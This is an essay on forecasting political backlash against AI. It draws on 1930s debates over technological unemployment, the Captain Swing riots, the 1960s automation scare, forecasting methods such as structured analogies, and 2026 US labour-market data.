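# Forecasting political backlash against AI from the 1930s dispute over technological unemployment

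## The dispute over machines and jobs in the 1930s

In the worst months of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job, and many Americans blamed machines. They wrote to newspapers and to Congress, some asking for a tax on machinery, others for a thirty-hour working week or limits on particular machines. Artificial intelligence has revived the fear of losing jobs to machines, now for office workers as well as factory workers. The 1930s are a rare and well-documented case of that fear becoming a political issue in a modern democracy with unions. The decade is therefore useful for forecasting a political backlash against AI, meaning public anger that has turned into concrete demands to tax, restrict or punish its use.

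### What technological unemployment means

The central term in the dispute was *technological unemployment*, which meant joblessness caused by methods that need less labour, when the displaced workers do not soon find other work. A man who lost his job to a light-bulb machine in March would count as technologically unemployed if he were still looking for work a year later, but not if he were pumping petrol by April.

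*What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) traces the phrase to an article that Sumner Slichter, an American labour economist, published in the *New Republic* in February 1928, twenty months before the stock market crash. Slichter thought that the business cycle was coming under control, and that unemployment from technical progress would stay "with us permanently".

People still quote the definition of technological unemployment that the British economist John Maynard Keynes gave in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described it as unemployment caused by ways of saving labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called this a new disease but "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. In the same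 essay, he blamed the slump partly on the world's banking system for keeping interest rates too high.

Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that use the phrase "technological unemployment" and found most of the definitions short and vague. Economists rarely specified how many people had to lose work, or for how long. If a whole trade disappeared and most of its members found other work within two years, one economist could count that as technological unemployment and another could cite the same figures against it. Much of the argument in the 1930s stemmed from this ambiguity, with union leaders citing job losses in particular trades and economists citing total employment.

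### The economic argument

By the 1930s, the standard reply to the fear of machines was more than a century old. Economists call it the compensation argument, and Jean-Baptiste Say, a Frenchman with experience of the cotton industry, set out a version in 1803. Say granted that machines put people out of work at first. According to the argument, however, machines also create jobs because people are needed to build, install and maintain them. Cheaper goods also leave buyers with money to spend on more of the same goods or on something else, and the makers of those goods then hire. Later versions added that new products create jobs, as when the car displaced coachmen but created work in garages.

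David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of the period, believed much the same until 1821, when he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting that view. He reasoned that a manufacturer who puts capital into a machine has less left over for wages, so the country's profits and rents can rise while the fund that supports its workers shrinks. He concluded that workers' fear of machinery was reasonable. He still opposed discouraging its use, because capital would move abroad and the jobs would go too. Say had made a similar point about banning machines in only one place, and opponents of such proposals have raised it ever since.

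By the 1920s most American economists sided with Say. According to Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides (2010), in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, some of them were unsettled by new productivity figures that government statisticians published between May and July 1927. The figures showed that in some industries output per worker was rising while employment was falling. Gottfried Haberler and Paul Douglas continued to argue that the economy would reabsorb displaced workers, but Alvin Hansen, Rexford Tugwell and the German émigré Emil Lederer doubted it.

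Slichter changed his mind during the debate. In 1929 he held that unemployment was fundamentally a matter of prices and wages, and that a machine that cut jobs in one industry could add them in another. By 1932 he treated labour-saving invention itself as the cause. He argued, roughly, that invention makes equipment cheaper relative to labour. Money wages are slow to fall, so as the prices of goods drop, each worker becomes more expensive in real terms. Managers then look for still more ways to do without workers. The money that buyers save may create new jobs, but Slichter saw no reason to expect as many jobs as were lost, or jobs that would suit the same people.

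Both camps accepted that machines displace people and that new work appears. They disagreed about how quickly wages and workers adjust, and nobody could settle the question with the data of the time. Economists then largely dropped the subject. In a 1942 article excerpted in EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), the economist Hans Neisser complained that the theory of technological unemployment was "a stepchild of economic science" that most American textbook writers preferred not to mention.

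### From 1927 to 1941

The yearly unemployment rates below come from *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (Lebergott, 1957) and are percentages of the civilian labour force.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Events in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 4.1 | New productivity figures appear; the American Federation of Labor starts monthly counts of jobless members |
| 1928 | 4.4 | Slichter's article; Senator Robert Wagner's first unemployment bills; Senate hearings open in December |
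| 1929 | 3.2 | Factory output peaks in June; the stock market crashes in October |
| 1930 | 8.9 | William Green testifies to Congress in June; Keynes publishes his essay in October |
| 1932 | 23.6 | Newspapers take up the Technocracy movement late in the year |
| 1933 | 24.9 | The peak; Franklin Roosevelt takes office and begins the New Deal |
| 1935 | 20.1 | The Social Security Act brings in unemployment compensation |
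| 1937 | 14.3 | The low point of the recovery years, before a new recession in the autumn |
| 1938 | 19.0 | The relapse; the Fair Labor Standards Act sets a 44-hour week and a minimum wage |
| 1940 | 14.6 | The government begins its monthly household survey of employment |
| 1941 | 9.9 | War production takes up the unemployed, and interest in machine taxes fades |

Yearly averages blur the turning points in unemployment. The National Bureau of Economic Research's monthly series, *Unemployment Rate for United States*, peaks at 25.6 per cent in May 1933 and falls to 11.0 per cent in July 1937. It then rises to 20.0 per cent by June 1938 and falls to 3.6 per cent by December 1941. The series is not usable for the period before the crash, because it gives an implausibly low rate of 0.04 per cent for August 1929.

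Lebergott counted people on federal work-relief projects as unemployed. *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (Darby, 1975) counts them as employed, which lowers the unemployment rate for 1934 to 1941 by four to seven percentage points. For 1936, the rate falls by 6.9 points, from about 17 per cent to 10. Darby's figures are the better measure of who had a wage, but Lebergott's may be more useful for forecasting backlash, since a machinist on work relief may well have gone on blaming the machine that replaced him.

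The worry about machines took hold before anyone had either set of numbers, when people were still guessing how many were out of work. The monthly household survey dates only from 1940, and officials worked out the figures for 1929 to 1939 afterwards, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*.

Machines explain little of the rise in unemployment from 3 to 25 per cent. Factories did not acquire eight times as much labour-saving equipment in those four years, and Lebergott's rate for 1948 was 3.4 per cent, even though machines had improved and the wartime army had long since been demobilised. Darby blamed the Federal Reserve, and most economists since have attributed the slump to some form of collapse in spending. The public's belief that machines had caused the unemployment was often right about a particular trade and mostly wrong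 about the slump, but it still had political consequences.

### The groups involved

The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's main trade union federation, led by William Green, had accepted machinery before the Depression began. From 1925 its policy was to claim higher wages as productivity rose. The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* (1927) described organised labour as having officially given up its opposition to new machines. It argued that employers had not kept their side of the bargain, and warned that the old hostility remained and could resurface in a crisis. Labour's left was harsher. Ebert's *Reviewing the Historical Theory of Mechanization* (1930) used the AFL leadership's own prediction that displacement would continue to challenge the reassuring theory that machinery never causes lasting job losses.

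Technocracy was the most spectacular and shortest-lived of the groups. Its leader, Howard Scott, directed a survey of North American energy use and industry with engineers at Columbia University. The Technocrats argued that machinery had broken the price system because an economy that pays people for their hours cannot sell its output when it needs fewer and fewer hours. They wanted engineers to run industry and distribute purchasing power in units of energy. Newspapers made them famous in the last weeks of 1932, and the group had split by the end of January 1933. Technocracy produced no bill for Congress to vote on, but it spread the idea that the machine had caused the Depression. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, gives an example typical of the time, a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour when a man had once needed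 eight hours to make 450.

Manufacturers defended machines. The National Association of Manufacturers lobbied against one of Wagner's bills in 1930, and *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (Bix, 2000) describes the publicity campaign that company leaders and scientists ran later in the decade. The New Deal drew on people who had been in the argument from the start. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, had spoken at the same 1930 hearings as Green, when she was New York's industrial commissioner. Tugwell, one of the doubting economists, became a presidential adviser. Wagner wrote the proposal behind the unemployment compensation in the 1935 Act.

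### William Green before Congress, June 1930

On 11 June 1930, eight months after the crash, the House Judiciary Committee opened two days of hearings on Wagner's bills to plan public works ahead of slumps and set up public employment offices. The hearing record, *Unemployment in the United States* (1930), is the clearest statement of what organised labour wanted when it became easy to blame machines for unemployment.

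Green gave many examples of machines replacing workers. In 1918 a man made 40 light bulbs in a day, and a year later a machine could make 73,000 in 24 hours. Green stated that each machine threw 992 men out of work. By his own figures it did a day's work for 1,825 men, so the 992 must come from some other count, and both numbers assume that nobody buys more bulbs when they get cheaper. His written statement, also in *Unemployment in the United States*, lists musicians losing work to recorded sound, Morse operators to the teletype and printers to the teletypesetter. He wrote that losing a job was bad, but losing a trade was "a catastrophe".

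Green's national figures were stronger than his anecdotes. Between 1899 and 1909, factory output grew 59 per cent and the number of factory workers grew 40 per cent. Between 1919 and 1929, output grew 42 per cent while the number of workers fell by 585,000. Green acknowledged that garages, hotels, barber shops and the professions were hiring, but he thought them far too small to make up the difference. He cited a study of 754 people laid off from factories, only 15 per cent of whom had found work in these newer lines. Union records for June 1929, the peak of the boom, showed 9 per cent of members jobless. Lebergott later estimated unemployment across the whole labour force that year at 3.2 per cent. This suggests that the economy was absorbing people better than Green believed, though not that laid-off factory workers did well in their new jobs.

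Andrew Montague, a congressman from Virginia, asked Green whether he would correct the situation by prohibiting invention, an idea that another member of the committee had apparently suggested. "Certainly not", Green replied. *Unemployment in the United States* records him saying that "Labor is not opposed to the introduction of mechanical devices", but it wanted a share of the benefits, and help from government and society for the men displaced by machines. Emanuel Celler of New York proposed a milder measure, asking whether employers could time the arrival of new machines to a period when the displaced men could find other jobs. Green said labour had not asked for that.

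Green asked for shorter hours. He told the committee that if there was not enough work for everyone on a five-day week, there should be a four-day week, brought about "through private industry" and not by law. When Hatton Sumners of Texas asked whether the big proposition, distributing the gains from improved machinery, would have to be dealt with later, Green agreed that it was another phase of the problem.

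In the first year of the slump, the leader of the unions was more moderate about machines than some of the congressmen questioning him. This one hearing can't stand for the whole decade, since unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent that year and was on its way to 25 per cent. But it is a reason not to assume that the best-organised victims of a technology will lead the call to stop it. *The Machine Taxers* (Woirol, 2018) shows that the demand for machine taxes came largely from outside the unions, in conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers, and had almost no support from economists.

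### The histories, and the question about AI

Four books and articles are the main histories of the dispute. Bix follows the public argument group by group, covering government, labour, popular culture, business and scientists. Woirol's 1996 book, *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates*, covers the economists' debates in the 1930s and 1960s, and his 2018 article recovers the history of the machine-tax movement. Jerry Prout's *Chasing Automation* (2022) follows the legislation from 1921 to 1966. Holmes notes in her 2024 review of Prout's book, *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation*, that his reformers never got an answer to their central question, whether machines destroy more jobs than they create.

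A forecaster can also leave that question open, because Congress acted in the 1930s without an answer to it. The forecaster is using the record to predict what people will demand if American unemployment rises and they blame AI, how soon they will demand it, how far each demand will get from opinion to enforced law, and whether any of this will slow AI development or change its direction.

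## Choosing what to forecast and how to learn from one historical case

In May 2026 the Swiss newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* reported a growing backlash against AI, according to the summary by Wyler (2026) in *What history can teach us about AI backlash*. The newspaper reported that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that nearly 30 per cent of knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Europe were sabotaging their employers' AI plans. The same month the political scientist Andrew Hall argued, in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, that the real political backlash had not started. Both could be right, since the newspaper was counting attacks and sabotage while Hall was waiting for political action. A forecast of "a backlash by mid-2026" could therefore have been judged right or wrong, depending on which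 definition was used.

### Outcomes that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names a measure, a place, a date and a test that people who disagree about AI would apply the same way. A workable test is which of six stages, from public opinion to enforcement, a demand has reached. The table follows one imaginary measure, a federal tax on American firms that replace workers with AI, through all six.

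| Stage | Question to answer on 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|
| Opinion | Do at least half the adults in a named national poll support the tax? |
| Proposal | Has a member of Congress introduced a bill containing it? |
| Hearing or ballot | Has a congressional committee held a hearing on the bill? |
| Passage by one chamber | Has the House or the Senate passed it? |
| Law | Has the president signed it, or Congress overridden a veto? |
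| Enforcement that changes what firms do | Has the government collected the tax, and have firms changed their hiring or their use of AI because of it? |

Public opinion is a weak guide to the other five. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), Hall compares AI with social media, which Americans have disliked for ten years without any meaningful political action. Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. People readily tell pollsters that they dislike AI, but according to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned anything to do with it when a Fox poll in spring 2026 asked them to volunteer their top concern.

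Passage by one chamber is a separate stage because the House and Senate often disagree. A bill that passes one chamber and dies in the other has far more support than one that never left committee, but a list of enacted laws would include neither. The last stage, a law's effect on firms, matters most for AI development and is the hardest to judge. For example, a tax that exempted most employers would count as a law but change little for firms. Regulation needs its own forecasting question because some demands skip stages, as when a state regulator restricts AI without any vote.

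Anger over lost jobs can also lead to measures that aren't aimed at the technology. *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a 2026 study of 33 parliaments, distinguishes compensating people for losses from accelerating AI and from constraining it. A retraining scheme and a tax on AI may come from the same anger, but only the tax counts as backlash. A forecast that combined the two would predict both poorly.

### When to start the clock

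The 1930s can also suggest how fast a backlash might develop, but the lag depends on which event the forecaster measures from. William Green testified at a hearing in June 1930. That was about three years after James Davis, the Secretary of Labor, asked in 1927 whether automatic machinery would leave "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment" (quoted in ITIF 2018), and eight months after the crash of October 1929. Measured from the peak of unemployment in May 1933, the lag is minus 35 months, because the hearing came before the peak.

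Warnings make a poor starting point because they recur. ITIF's list runs from Davis through President Kennedy in 1962 and a committee of intellectuals in 1964 to the economist Wassily Leontief in 1983, so a forecaster would have to decide which one counts as the first. Nobody can identify a peak until it has passed. The start of a sustained rise in unemployment is the most practical choice, since it shows up in the monthly figures within a few months. It also suits a conditional forecast, such as "if unemployment starts to climb, a committee will hold a hearing within a year".

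Even that starting point misses some of the politics, because the Senate opened hearings on unemployment in December 1928, ten months before the crash. AI might also reduce employment slowly, as firms leave jobs unfilled, in which case there might never be a starting point to count from.

### Structured analogies

People who forecast from history tend to stop at the first case that fits. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure to prevent this. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases. Each expert lists as many cases as possible before judging how similar they are. The expert then notes similarities and differences, scores each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened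 in each case. The administrator, not the expert, turns these answers into a forecast using a rule set beforehand. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case with the highest score.

A 2004 working paper of the same title describes the eight real conflicts on which they tested the procedure, including a hostile telecoms takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts, emailed them to experts on conflict and forecasting, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each.

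| Forecasts | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28 |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32 |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46 |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38 |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56 |
| Two or more analogies, and direct experience of the closest | 60 |

The number of cases an expert knew made more difference than seniority. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. Someone who knows only the Great Depression has one case and belongs in the 38 per cent row. The mechanical rule also helped. In 22 instances an expert's forecast contradicted their own analogies, and those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the rule.

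The evidence is thin, though. The 60 per cent figure rests on 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign people to methods at random. They also classed experts who could think of no analogy as unaided forecasters, so some of the gap may come from what people knew rather than from the procedure. None of the outcomes specified timing, so the method is untested for predicting lags.

A later test was closer to the politics of AI because it used government policies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the take-up of a laptop subsidy for students and an internet-safety course for parents. A simplified version of structured analogies improved accuracy by only 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. In this version the experts made the final forecast themselves, the step at which Green and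 Armstrong's experts had gone wrong. A group that reached a consensus through discussion improved accuracy by 54.4 per cent, but it was only five people at one dinner. Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration, so it is still unclear whether to forecast alone or in a group.

Breaking a forecast into parts has somewhat better support. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite 15 tests in which this method cut error by 42 per cent when uncertainty was high. For AI, a forecaster would separately estimate whether unemployment will rise, whether people will blame AI, and how far each measure will then advance.

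### Errors in learning from a single case

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped design a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had fared, and the colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and none had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The colleague had known the base rate (how often an outcome occurred in similar cases) all along but had not thought to use it.

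The 1930s can't give a forecaster a base rate of that kind. With only one case, a measure's success rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether Congress passed it, and neither is a usable probability. Counting individual bills, state legislatures and trades gives a larger sample and is worth doing. But all 48 states were in the same slump under the same president, so they provide much less evidence than 48 independent cases would.

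Forecasters can also settle too easily on a famous episode. When the Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the closest match and considered no others. Green and Armstrong point out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The Depression is a similarly tempting match because it is so well known. A 1960s essay on automation in The New York Review of Books used the old saying "For example is no proof" to object to this kind of reasoning.

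Leaving out failed bills causes a related error. Laws are easy to look up, but most bills die in committee and histories leave them out. A forecaster who starts with the laws of the 1930s will see only bills that passed, and so cannot estimate how likely a bill was to pass. Avoiding this takes the tedious work of listing the bills first and then finding out what happened to each.

Politics also differs by country, and the six stages are based on the American system. In Britain, a government with a majority can usually get its bills through the House of Commons, so passage by one chamber is much weaker evidence of popular demand there. A foreign case can still help with the earlier stages, such as whether job losses make people angry enough to act.

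### The Captain Swing riots, 1830-32

The best-measured case of violence against machines comes from England. Farm labourers there in the early nineteenth century earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating the grain loose with hand flails. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. On 28 August 1830, a crowd of 400 labourers in Kent destroyed their landlord's machine. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, many in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

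Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify parishes with threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. Something other than the machines might have caused this difference, so they also compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. Clay parishes also had fewer riots in 1830-32, though they had been no calmer than other parishes before then.

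This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives more than six extra riots per machine, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4, and the average parish had only 0.3 riots in total. Missing records probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had an advertisement mentioning one.

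Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed the commons and left labourers nowhere to graze a cow. These two differences are only correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive.

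The labourers had no vote, so their demand never went through a hearing or a ballot. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the riot areas. That claim appears in neither the abstract nor the conclusions of the published article, so it deserves little weight.

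Voth doubts that AI will cause anything similar. He told *NZZ am Sonntag* that this would require large-scale job losses to hit people with strong common interests at the same time and in the same place, and asked what an office worker at the insurer Swiss Re has in common with a skilled programmer. This is a good argument about riots but a weaker one about laws, because people scattered across a country can vote for the same tax without ever meeting.

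### The American automation scare of the early 1960s

The second case is less violent and politically much closer to the present. American unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, after a recession began in April 1960. In February 1961 *Time* reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation (excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014). In 1963 *Life* photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace (described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*). The historian Andrew Meade McGee calls the mood an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*.

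The political response was mild, and some of it was slow:

| Event | Date | Months since the recession began |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy proposes retraining several hundred thousand workers | May 1961 | 13 |
| The retraining programme becomes law | March 1962 | 23 |
| A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on an automation commission | July 1964 | 51 |
| President Johnson signs the commission into law | August 1964 | 52 |
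| The commission reports | February 1966 | 70 |

The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) dates the hearing to 6 July, so the bill creating the commission became law about six weeks later. By then unemployment was back at around 5 per cent, and a review of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books noted that the economy was already booming. When the report came out, the rate was 3.8 per cent.

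*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, found that automation had displaced particular workers but had not caused the high general level of unemployment. The commission blamed weak demand, and calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of economic growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising in the late 1950s. The report's best-known line is "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission recommended public jobs for the hard-core unemployed, a floor under family incomes and up to 14 years of free education. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in the introduction that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technology down. Three union leaders on the commission signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. Thomas Watson of IBM dissociated himself from any recommendation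 involving computers, because his company made them.

Of the six stages, retraining and the commission both reached the stage of becoming law, but neither restricted the use of machines. Unemployment had risen by 2.1 percentage points, and many people had blamed automation. That rise is close to the increase of about two points that Hall proposes as the trigger for a populist backlash against AI.

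### Matching the cases to the forecast

The similarity scores for the three cases should depend on how many people lose their jobs. If unemployment rises by two or three percentage points, the early 1960s deserve the highest score, since the institutions were nearly the same as today's and the jobs at risk already included office work. The likely result would be retraining and an official inquiry. If unemployment reaches the 10 to 20 per cent that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of, the 1930s are the closer match. The Swing riots are most useful for forecasting local violence in places where many people in the same trade lose their work.

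In a fourth case, unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, and Leontief warned about machines the following year. No comparable panic about automation followed because, according to The Wilson Quarterly, most Americans blamed Japanese imports.

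## Estimating when lost jobs will be blamed on AI

Voters who want to tax or restrict a technology have usually decided that it put people out of work, but they can be wrong. In the 1930s many Americans blamed factory machines for a slump that had other causes. Meanwhile, AT&T was replacing its telephone operators with machines and mostly leaving them to find new work on their own. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when people will blame AI for lost jobs separately from when AI will eliminate jobs.

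### What machines did to jobs between 1929 and 1941

The economic historian Alexander Field proposed in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that American business adopted new technology faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measured this by multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He compared one business peak with the next so that idle factories in the slump would not distort the result. According to a Hoover Institution review of Field's later book, about as many people were working in 1941 as in 1929, with about as much capital, and they produced 33 to 40 per cent more.

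With the methods of 1941, then, firms could have made everything they made in 1929 with about a quarter fewer workers. But these gains came too slowly for machines to be the main cause of unemployment in the early 1930s. Productivity grew by an average of 2.3 to 2.8 per cent a year, which comes to 10 to 12 per cent over the four years to 1933. If firms had made no more goods than in 1929 and turned every gain into layoffs, about one worker in ten would have lost a job. Unemployment actually rose by nearly 22 percentage points, and output fell, which better machines don't explain.

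Machines may have had more to do with the slow recovery. By 1941 firms were producing at least a third more than in 1929 with about the same number of workers. The labour force had grown, and unemployment was still 9.9 per cent.

Most of the horror stories came from factories, where the case against machines is even weaker. Americans were angriest about factory machines in the 1930s, but Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, found that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s. Manufacturing's share of productivity growth in the private economy outside farming fell from 83 per cent in the 1920s to 48 per cent afterwards.

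The economic historians Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer dispute Field's claim that the 1930s had the century's highest rate of productivity growth. They rebuilt the estimates for 1899 to 1941 with more sectors and better measures of labour quality, and found lower growth than earlier researchers had. Field restated his case in 2026 in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*. If his critics are right, machines account for even less of the unemployment.

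### The telephone operators

National averages can't show what happened to the people whose jobs a machine took. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand at a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of the country's telephone network. It converted cities at different times, so economists can compare women in cities that had changed over with women in cities that had not.

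Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared successive cohorts of young women before and after each city's first changeover to see what happened to girls who grew up too late to become operators. They also traced operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses to the next census ten years later, and compared each one with other working women of the same age, race, marital status, neighbourhood and other characteristics.

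The two economists wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone operators fell quickly and permanently, by 50 to 80 per cent. Later cohorts were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because offices hired more clerks and lower-skilled service work grew, some of it in new occupations. But after ten years, the women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to be in a lower-paying occupation or not working.

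Both sides in the old dispute could have cited these results. The economy replaced the jobs, as the compensation argument predicted, but Slichter was right to doubt that the new jobs would suit the same people. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, one of the two economists added some openly speculative remarks about the politics. AT&T talked publicly about retraining, but few of the operators later held other jobs in the telephone industry, and what happened to them depended mainly on their employer.

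### How machines got the blame

People were blaming machines for unemployment before the Depression began. According to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*, a New York Times headline writer did so in February 1928, when unemployment was a little above 4 per cent. Harry Jerome recalled in *Mechanization in Industry* that "technological unemployment" became a common term in the 1920s because many people seemed to be out of work even though industry was fairly busy.

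Something similar happened after the trough. Between 1933 and 1937 employment recovered more slowly than output, and Fledderus and Van Kleek noted that people used the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more. In both periods people could see busy factories and idle workers at the same time. People can blame a plain collapse on other things, such as banks, but they are more likely to blame machines when output rises without new jobs. The gap between output and jobs may therefore be a better warning for forecasters than the unemployment rate.

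Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now*, treats such beliefs as epidemics. A story spreads while people pass it on faster than they forget it. Once they forget it faster than they pass it on, it fades, though it may return later in an altered form. His example is Robert Theobald, whose 1963 book called for a guaranteed income. Theobald was briefly more famous than Paul Samuelson, the leading economist of the day, and is now almost forgotten. The Technocracy craze of 1932-33 also rose and fell, within about two months.

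The model is a weak forecasting tool because nobody can measure in advance how contagious a story will be, and Shiller offers examples rather than a test. But it draws attention to what makes a story easy to repeat. The 1930 hearing record, *Unemployment in the United States*, includes a claim that 100 shoe machines had replaced 25,000 men, which anyone could remember and pass on. Nobody had a matching story about the jobs that machines created, because a young woman who became a filing clerk in 1935 had no reason to connect her job with the dial telephone.

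Shiller also argues that people fear having to take a demeaning job as much as having no job. The unemployment rate would not reflect that fear, since an operator who ended up cleaning offices counts as employed.

### What polls in the 1930s asked

Polls from the 1930s give only indirect evidence about how many Americans blamed machines for unemployment. In 1932 the market-research firm Houser Associates interviewed a representative cross-section of voters for Herbert Hoover's re-election campaign. The political scientist Helmut Norpoth recovered the results in *The American Voter in 1932* (2018). Although unemployment was 23.6 per cent, most voters, including many Roosevelt supporters, did not see the government as the main culprit. That left room for them to blame something else, but the results don't show how much they blamed machines.

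The Pew Research Center (2010) compared Gallup's 1936 and 1937 polls on government and the economy with its own polls. It concluded that Americans in the Depression wanted more from government, on many counts, than Americans did in 2010. They were also more optimistic, despite being much worse off.

In November 1939 Gallup asked, "What do you think is the most important problem before the American people today?" The compilation *Election 1940* gives the leading answers as keeping out of war (47 per cent), solving unemployment (24 per cent) and recovery for business (6 per cent). War had broken out in Europe ten weeks earlier. Unemployment was still between 14 and 19 per cent, but three-quarters of people put something else first. Gallup also asked for a problem, not its cause, so a printer who blamed the teletypesetter for lost jobs would have answered "unemployment".

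Pollsters did ask about automation later. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that in 1965 the Louis Harris firm found only 8 per cent of Americans felt threatened by automation at work, while more than three in four said it would make no difference. Congress had created the national commission on automation the year before, so it evidently did not need most Americans to feel threatened before it acted. Between 1983 and 2003 the National Science Foundation ran eight surveys asking whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate", in the wording given by GovAI's *Trend across time*. Respondents were making a prediction, and someone can predict a net loss of jobs without blaming computers for any particular layoff.

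### American jobs at the end of 2026

The US unemployment rate reached a four-year high in November 2025, after rising about six-tenths of a point that year, according to Fortune (2025). In mid-2026, when the rate was 4.2 per cent, economists surveyed by the Indeed Hiring Lab expected it to reach about 4.4 per cent by the end of the year. By November 2026 it had instead fallen to 4.0 per cent, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

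In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, had reached a similar conclusion by sorting occupations by their exposure to AI. Since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were driving the increase, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

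The evidence on hiring is less reassuring. *No Widespread Displacement …*, an August 2026 Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers traced the gap to people firms never hired, and named AI as a possible cause.

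A trend line drawn before the pandemic is an unreliable baseline for 2026. Andrew Hall notes in Free Systems that the unemployment rate of recent graduates overtook that of all workers in late 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a small group. AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job and has had little effect on the national unemployment rate.

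Companies themselves have started attributing layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. The pace of attributed layoffs may be rising. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, Straits Times, 2026) put the jobs lost to AI in 2026 at more than 115,000 by early June, although the two counts may not use the same method.

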